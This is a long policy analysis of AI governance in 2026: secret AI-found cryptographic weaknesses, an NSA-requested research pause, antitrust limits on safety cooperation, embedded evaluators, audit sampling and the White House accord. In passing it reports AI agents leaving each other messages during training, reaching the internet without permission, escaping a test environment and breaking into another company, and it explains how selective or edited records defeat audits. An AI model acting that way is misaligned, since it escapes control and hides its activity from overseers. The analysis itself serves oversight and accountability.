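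The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials added that the findings did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, publicly supported a faster move.

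Officials therefore told people both to hurry and not to worry, but would not name the affected systems. Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by publishing a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and the companies later explained that it was unrelated to the secret findings. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from exposure. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

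The companies said in their statement of 5 December that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use. The December findings did, which is a good reason to keep the methods secret until the owners of those systems have replaced the weak parts. The case for keeping the algorithms' names secret is weaker, since owners need to know what to replace. But attackers could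 also learn from a name where to look, and a capable AI model might then find the weakness much faster than owners can replace the software.

### What an outsider can check

Some cryptographic findings are easy to verify once someone publishes them. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to judge whether the statement proved is the one that matters. Outsiders have neither code nor a proof for the December findings.

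| What the companies said | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses exist | Nothing directly |
| They are not an immediate threat | Nothing, without knowing the algorithms and the cost of an attack |
| The companies told the government promptly | Nothing, because they withheld the dates of discovery |
| The post-quantum standards are unaffected | The standards are public, so anyone can search for an attack, but finding none proves little |
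| Their own systems will move to the new standards in the first half of 2027 | Which methods their public servers support, but not what they use internally |
| They are strengthening safeguards against new attacks | How released models respond to requests, but not how internal ones do |

The best support for the companies' account is the joint statement that Matishak and Martin quote, in which the NSA and the two other federal offices agreed that the discoveries affect some systems now in use. The companies are therefore unlikely to have invented the result. But the officials published no evidence that outsiders could examine, and an ordinary bank still can't work out how exposed it is.

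The companies could make the dates checkable without revealing any mathematics by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from a document, for each of their original write-ups. When they later released a write-up, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the document had existed when the hash was published. This would not show when the researchers made the discovery, so it works best if companies publish the hash as soon as they report to the government.

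In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian proposes that the government brief cryptographers and allow them to talk, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for the government instead of the NSA. The choice of agency matters because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes. It may therefore have a reason to keep a weakness secret other than giving the public time to repair it. No evidence has emerged that the NSA acted on such a reason here, and its call for faster upgrades suggests that it did not.

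### The pause and the case against it

Two unnamed sources in a Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reported the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement.

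The sources also said the NSA was considering rules for future work. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the agency would get a first look at significant code-breaking results, and commercial users would find it harder to use AI models to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they were formal requirements, companies would have a duty to report significant code-breaking results instead of giving warnings voluntarily, and the category of results would be narrow enough for most companies to recognise.

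The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people can trust a cryptographic system only because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Stopping American researchers would leave the weaknesses for others to find, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest would make the same argument.

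VandeHei reports that intelligence officials have a different fear, that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause leaves less to steal, but it also delays the defenders. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography and Chinese developers have kept working, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

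Goldwasser is probably right about a long halt, but a short one is easier to defend while companies secure their results and officials work out who is exposed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when". But the clearance rule would have no obvious end date, and one of Reuters' sources said it could leave some foreign cryptographers unable to read their own results.

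The request may also discourage other developers from reporting, since the government reportedly asked companies that had volunteered a dangerous finding to stop the work that produced it.

### When safety talks break antitrust law

When companies keep information from governments and the public, they usually do so by choice, but they withhold some information from competitors as a legal precaution. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

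Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but it can help competitors coordinate, and a court may treat it as evidence that they did. Its legality depends mostly on what they exchange and what they do with it.

A developer's safety team can probably send rivals a new jailbreak, a few sample prompts and a suggested fix without violating antitrust law, provided each recipient decides for itself whether and how to change its model. The information is technical, improves every product, and reveals nothing about prices or plans. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission similarly advised that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

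If the same companies held a call about the jailbreak and agreed not to release their next models before March, customers would lose months of possible competition for their business. The companies could say they acted for safety, but this defence has failed before. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument and said that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the matter to Congress.

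Many useful conversations fall between these examples. A company might tell its rivals that it is delaying its own launch by six weeks to repair a flaw. Even if it asks for nothing in return, each rival then knows that it can delay too without losing customers. It is safer to describe the flaw and leave out the date. A shared safety test is also less risky if each company decides for itself what to do with the results than if the companies agree that nobody will release a model that fails.

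Companies can also use joint safety work to hide an agreement to do less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a cooperative programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop and install them. The carmakers settled the case. AI developers could similarly agree on a weak monitoring standard so that none of them has to pay for a better one.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI in news reports). According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which they say could harm paying subscribers. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements about slowing down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

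To win, the plaintiffs must show an agreement, since several companies can lawfully reach the same conclusion on their own. Chief executives' separate public statements that AI should slow down do not clearly show an agreement. But a few days before the suit, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Whatever the court decides, company lawyers now have a reason to advise executives to say less about such talks, including the parts that would be legal.

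### Who wants a waiver

In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier developers to coordinate with help from the US and other democratic governments. He hoped they could agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Because such limits could violate antitrust law, he wanted the government to grant waivers. Altman replied that he would welcome a federal framework, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports both positions.

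Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Altman is right that a company can improve its monitoring, pause its own training or warn a rival about a jailbreak without an antitrust exemption. Amodei is right that a binding limit on the speed of development is different. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, and a promise by all of them to slow down together is the sort of agreement that antitrust law exists to prevent.

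Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" behind a waiver. He has an obvious interest, because he competes with those companies and would be bound by standards he had no part in writing, but antitrust law is supposed to protect that interest. His objection is strongest against mandatory standards and limits on the pace of development, which large developers could design to suit themselves. It is weak against an exchange of jailbreaks, particularly one that smaller companies can join.

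AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

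Some lawyers think competition law already gives AI companies enough room to cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes to coordination offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors about this, and one of the positions it offered them was that courts can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

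Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. The letter doesn't stop customers from suing, and a waiver from an enforcement agency wouldn't either. The September lawsuit came from consumers, so companies that want full protection need a statute.

The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, and participants get a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A safety agreement made this way would answer part of Gomez's objection, because officials would be present, but it would need an administration willing to sponsor it.

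### What the law on cyber threats already protects

Congress has already created a narrow antitrust exemption for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. It also protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. When a company sends an indicator to the federal government, the information is exempt from public-records requests and keeps its trade-secret status, and regulators generally can't use it to punish the company's lawful activities. The Act combines most of the legal protections that AI developers need.

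The Act protects information about threats to computer systems. Many dangers from AI models are of another kind, so the Act does not cover everything companies might want to share.

| Information a developer might share | Does the 2015 Act protect it? |
|---|---|
| Technical traces of agents that broke into another company | Probably |
| A software flaw that let a model escape its test environment | Probably |
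| A weakness in a widely used encryption algorithm | Probably |
| A jailbreak that makes a model give advice on biological weapons | Doubtful, because the safeguard it defeats does not protect a computer system |
| A test result showing that a model could help someone make such a weapon | Almost certainly not |
| Signs that a rival is copying a model through ordinary accounts | Doubtful; the Act excludes mere breaches of consumer terms of service |
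| A planned release date | No; the Act does not permit exchanges about future competitive plans |

If the Act was in force in May, OpenAI could probably have relied on it to warn other developers about agents reaching the internet without permission, so antitrust law does not explain well why there is no known warning. It better explains caution about sharing warnings of dangerous biological capabilities, although a purely technical warning would probably be lawful even without special protection.

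The Act is also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension, so companies have to keep checking whether the protection still applies. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill to create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI developers sharing threat information.

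A bill of this kind would be most useful if it covered dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards as well as attacks on computers, and kept the 2015 Act's ban on discussing future business plans. Lawmakers would also have to prevent companies from using it to avoid enforcement. A developer that expected an investigation could send the government everything it knew and then argue that regulators may not use any of it. The law could prevent this by protecting the warning itself and letting regulators act on the same facts if they found them in the company's own records.

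## Checks by outside evaluators and auditors

Readers can't tell from a company's report on itself whether the report is true or complete. Omissions are the harder problem, because outsiders can test some published claims, such as Anthropic's attack on HAWK, but can't test a finding that the company never mentioned. Anthropic's Dario Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", even though the company's documents on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

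Outside accountants check companies' financial statements, and outside inspectors visit food factories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than either, and that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

### Testing, auditing and investigating

Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Auditors check whether the company keeps its promises, and investigators work out what happened in a particular incident and why. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked frontier developers to allow all three kinds of work.

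OpenAI expects its staff to pause a suspicious run within 30 minutes of an alert. Testing Astra could not show whether they do, but an auditor could find out by comparing the times of alerts and pauses in OpenAI's logs. The audit would not show whether Astra is dangerous, because a company whose promises are weak can keep them all and still build a dangerous model.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What can spoil it |
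|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The version the company uses or plans to release, its written reasoning, a copy that rarely refuses, time and computing power | The company supplies a different version or allows only a few days |
| Auditing conduct | Specific promises, internal logs, records of decisions, private conversations with staff | The promises are too vague to break, or the company selects the records |
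| Investigating an incident | Complete logs from before, during and after it, the model involved, the people who made the decisions | The company limits the period or the questions, or the logs are incomplete |

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) also distinguishes assessments by method. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they apply independent methods. Confirmation usually takes less work and can expose poor reasoning, but outsiders who only review the developer's tests may miss whatever those tests missed.

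Developers grant most of this access voluntarily. Apollo Research (2026) noted in May that several companies had chosen to let outsiders test models before release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Assessing training is important because OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages during training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other developers followed.

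On 18 September Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

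OpenAI has done less in public. Huamani and Chan reported that Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit. The company then signed the White House accord, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it appears not to have announced a resident team of its own. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. It seems to have come closest to embedding evaluators that summer, when METR and Redwood spent six days in its offices.

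### Who chooses, pays and dismisses them

Anthropic chose its own evaluators and can end their access. It gives workspace and equipment to METR's team, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is a non-profit that raises money from donors.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. But Accenture would struggle to meet a condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales.

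*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

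Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding its fourth incident. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 650 years to read them all. A team of that size has to rely on samples and on AI models that read transcripts for it, and such models made errors at OpenAI.

Anthropic's power to revoke access is the more serious problem, because it would affect even a large team with no friends at the company. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government supervisors, and the law requires it to show them its records. American national banks pay for their supervision, but through compulsory fees set by the regulator, so a bank can't punish a strict supervisor by withholding payment. This suggests that whether a company can stop paying its evaluators matters more than whether it pays them.

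Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in June. Its suggested national rules would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers pick the most lenient one. No such system exists yet, so Anthropic had to choose its own evaluator, and its current arrangement still has the weakness that the proposed rules are meant to remove.

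### Whether this amounts to oversight

In October, the law professor Evelyn Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. On 5 November, METR published two reports that provide some evidence.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had been harsher in May, before it had a resident team. It found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse (METR, 2026). These two public disagreements are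 some evidence that social ties have not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic publicly.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

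This reason is plausible, since a method that speeds up research is valuable to rivals and could make the race more dangerous. But almost any good evidence on this subject would reveal something about how Anthropic works. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might read it differently if they could see it. Readers know the evidence exists because METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

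The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions give a rough way to judge the arrangement.

| The letter's condition | METR's position at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write | METR reaches its own conclusions; some staff have social ties to AI companies |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part | Largely met, with METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
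| Evaluators can publish, subject to narrow, time-limited redaction | Anthropic has no veto over conclusions but can redact any non-public information |
| Evaluators are safe from retaliation and sure of their funding | Anthropic can end the access |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Access is "employee-like"; outsiders can't check how far it extends |

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution raised a related objection in September. She told Huamani and Chan that independent auditors will be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" step until companies settle the measures they are promising and make them public. Anthropic conceded part of this two days later in its Accenture announcement, which said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to fund them. METR has since published some of its terms, but the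 company still controls the arrangement. The Forum's letter suggests building on AEF-1, a set of standard terms that METR and a few other evaluators have started to use.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who signed the letter, is concerned about what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and clarity about who is responsible for what. She warned that without these, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

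The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 supports her argument. The bank had 31 supervisory findings still open when it failed. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had the access and legal authority that METR lacks, and they had seen many of the problems, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Auditors may also have little to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies seldom make structured safety claims that anyone could disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on alignment tests because training taught it to pass them.

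Cotra is right about the broad question of whether a model is safe, which an honest auditor could not answer with much confidence today. But an auditor could check narrower promises now, for example whether OpenAI monitors every run of Astra with tools, or whether Anthropic's classifiers cover all its traffic. Companies that want credit for outside audits should first rewrite their vaguer promises, such as Meta's promise to send summaries "as appropriate".

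### What a random sample can prove

Since evaluators can't read everything, much of their work depends on sampling. Suppose that one record in 10,000 shows a serious event. A record picked at random then has a 0.9999 chance of being harmless. The chance that all of n randomly picked records are harmless is 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of finding at least one serious event is:

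1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

| Records read | Chance of finding at least one serious event |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 10% |
| 10,000 | About 63% |
| 30,000 | About 95% |
| 46,000 | About 99% |

A sample of 10,000 contains one serious record on average, but some samples contain two or three and others none, so the chance of finding at least one is only 63%. The figures also hold only if the reader recognises every serious event in the sample. If an AI reader overlooks half of them, the chance with 30,000 records falls from 95% to about 78%.

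An evaluator who reads 30,000 records properly and finds no serious events can be about 95% confident that such events occur in fewer than one in 10,000 records. A company with 10 million records could still have several hundred serious events. If only one record in a million were serious, the evaluator would need to read about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

The calculation works only if the evaluator picks at random from the complete records. If the company removes all the serious records before handing over 30,000 others, the evaluator has no chance of finding one, and a larger sample would not help. If the company removes nine in ten of the serious records, the chance falls from 95% to about 26%. Editing has the same effect, because a transcript without the lines in which an agent used a stolen password may look ordinary.

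Outside checks can miss problems even when a company acts in good faith. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, so even checking every run it did search could not have revealed the January incident. A company might also hand over every record from one uneventful month, which would reveal little about the rest of the year.

Evaluators can protect themselves by drawing the sample from a full index of the company's runs. They also need to test whether the index is complete by comparing it with records the company keeps for other purposes, such as computing bills or network logs. A check of this kind by METR and Redwood exposed the missing transcripts at OpenAI.

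### Audits required by law

Lawmakers are starting to require outside checks. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports interest in mandatory audits in California and dozens of countries, though lawmakers there are still learning about the pitfalls. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

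The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the bill. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would instead place a team of federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* |
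|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits start in 2028 | Bill in the House | Proposal |
| Who checks | Independent auditors | Outside evaluators | Federal examiners |
| When | Once a year | During development | While companies build their models |

An annual audit suits checks on conduct, such as whether staff answered alerts on time over the past year, but it would be a poor way to catch trouble early. At OpenAI, only weeks passed between the first warning and the break-in, so an annual audit would probably have come too late. Embedded evaluators might have learned about the agents' behaviour in time if somebody had told them or they had been looking at the right logs.

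The November proposal is modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and on the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories. Examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. Federal agencies would first set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish them within six months. This would answer much of Cotra's objection if the agencies can agree on measurable levels, which the companies have struggled to do.

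A company could not choose or dismiss these examiners, so the proposal protects independence better than Anthropic's current arrangement does. But the government would have to compete with the companies being examined to hire people who understand frontier models. The examiners would also deal only with national security, so they would not cover a product that harms children. Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to share its views, which is partly why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors from plant to plant.

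Government evaluations also need outside review. The June executive order lets the NSA director both shape the cyber threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that combining these roles leaves nobody outside to catch errors. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to do the assessments and the agencies to make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

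*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, among five principles for legislation. Congress could meet most of the objections to private evaluators, without hiring a large federal staff, by having an agency assign approved teams to developers and pay them from a compulsory fee. Organisations such as METR could then do much the same work as now, but Anthropic could not replace them with someone more lenient.

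## Enforcement of pledges and laws

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that outside auditors would check their safety controls. The White House accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is more specific than the industry's earlier pledges to the US government, but it has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Penalties under state and European laws vary greatly in size.

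### Four commitments and five deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which fits on one page with a second page for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
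2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The first layer covers training, when OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

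The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the group has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). A company that ignored the instruction would therefore break no law unless another statute already required the report.

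The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, after the companies met with the force, the White House published the five dates that Stan lists.

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch how safely its models behave | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce its plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
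| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

These steps are easy to check, but they require very little. A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditor may also have no agreed standards to audit against for the first month. The board committee's first meeting is an aim, not a requirement, and is planned for no later than the day the standards are due. Its first review could therefore confirm that the standards exist on paper but could hardly show whether they work.

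The auditors report to the board, and the accord does not require anyone to disclose the findings to the public or a government. If an auditor found that a company had ignored an alert for two weeks, the directors could deal with it privately. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, so a company with weak standards could pass its audit more easily than one with demanding standards.

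### The case for the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the aim was to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He described the accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on. Trump's adviser David Sacks went further, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

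In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months, whereas Illinois's requirement for outside audits, the first by any state, doesn't take effect until 2028. A joint agreement also makes it easier for each company to accept an audit, because its rivals face the cost and embarrassment too.

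Critics doubt that companies will bear those costs for long without legal pressure. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the risks could be reduced only through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" (quoted in Duball). Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

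Zuckerberg used the same word as Amodei, so the signatories agree that more should follow, but they disagree about whether it should be law. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, partly because their models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. That complexity is a reason to give outsiders time, access and expert staff, which the accord's third layer assumes they can use, but it is a weak reason to leave out a penalty. A financial regulator can punish a bank for hiding an auditor's report without understanding every trade the bank makes.

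Companies have continued to make pledges elsewhere. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development in December. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. Readers can judge these pledges by looking at how companies treated the first set.

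### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had made the 2023 White House commitments. Apple had become the sixteenth in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company shared information with governments. They collected documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to look for more. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and had to justify each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

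The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple worst, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic published evidence of a programme against insider threats. (The study's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% matches the individual scores.) Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so a low score does not prove that a model would be easy to steal. Still, each of the three indicators for this commitment was achievable, because at least one company had published enough to satisfy it.

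The four indicators on information sharing average 53%, but the scores within that average differ widely.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Set up or joined a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonged to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shared non-public information with governments | 2 |

Every company met the first indicator by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Joining a forum was the only definite step that companies had promised in the 2023 text on sharing. The researchers found no evidence that members used the consortium to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last indicator, through their testing agreements with the institute.

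The longer version of the study describes an earlier review with similar findings, a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review. Six of the first seven signatories told the journalist what they had done. The journalist found more evidence of progress on technical measures, such as testing models and watermarking their output, than on sharing information or public reporting.

The scores measure only what companies disclosed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the 2023 pledges did not require companies to publish evidence, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. The scores can also be too generous. Companies received full credit for some promises about watermarking sound and images because they made no models that produced either. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

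Wang and colleagues identify this uncertainty as the main design flaw of the 2023 commitments, because nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them or to inform the public. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of completion, suit each company's role in the industry, and include a way for the public to check them, such as a transparency report after six months.

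### What the scores predict for the new accord

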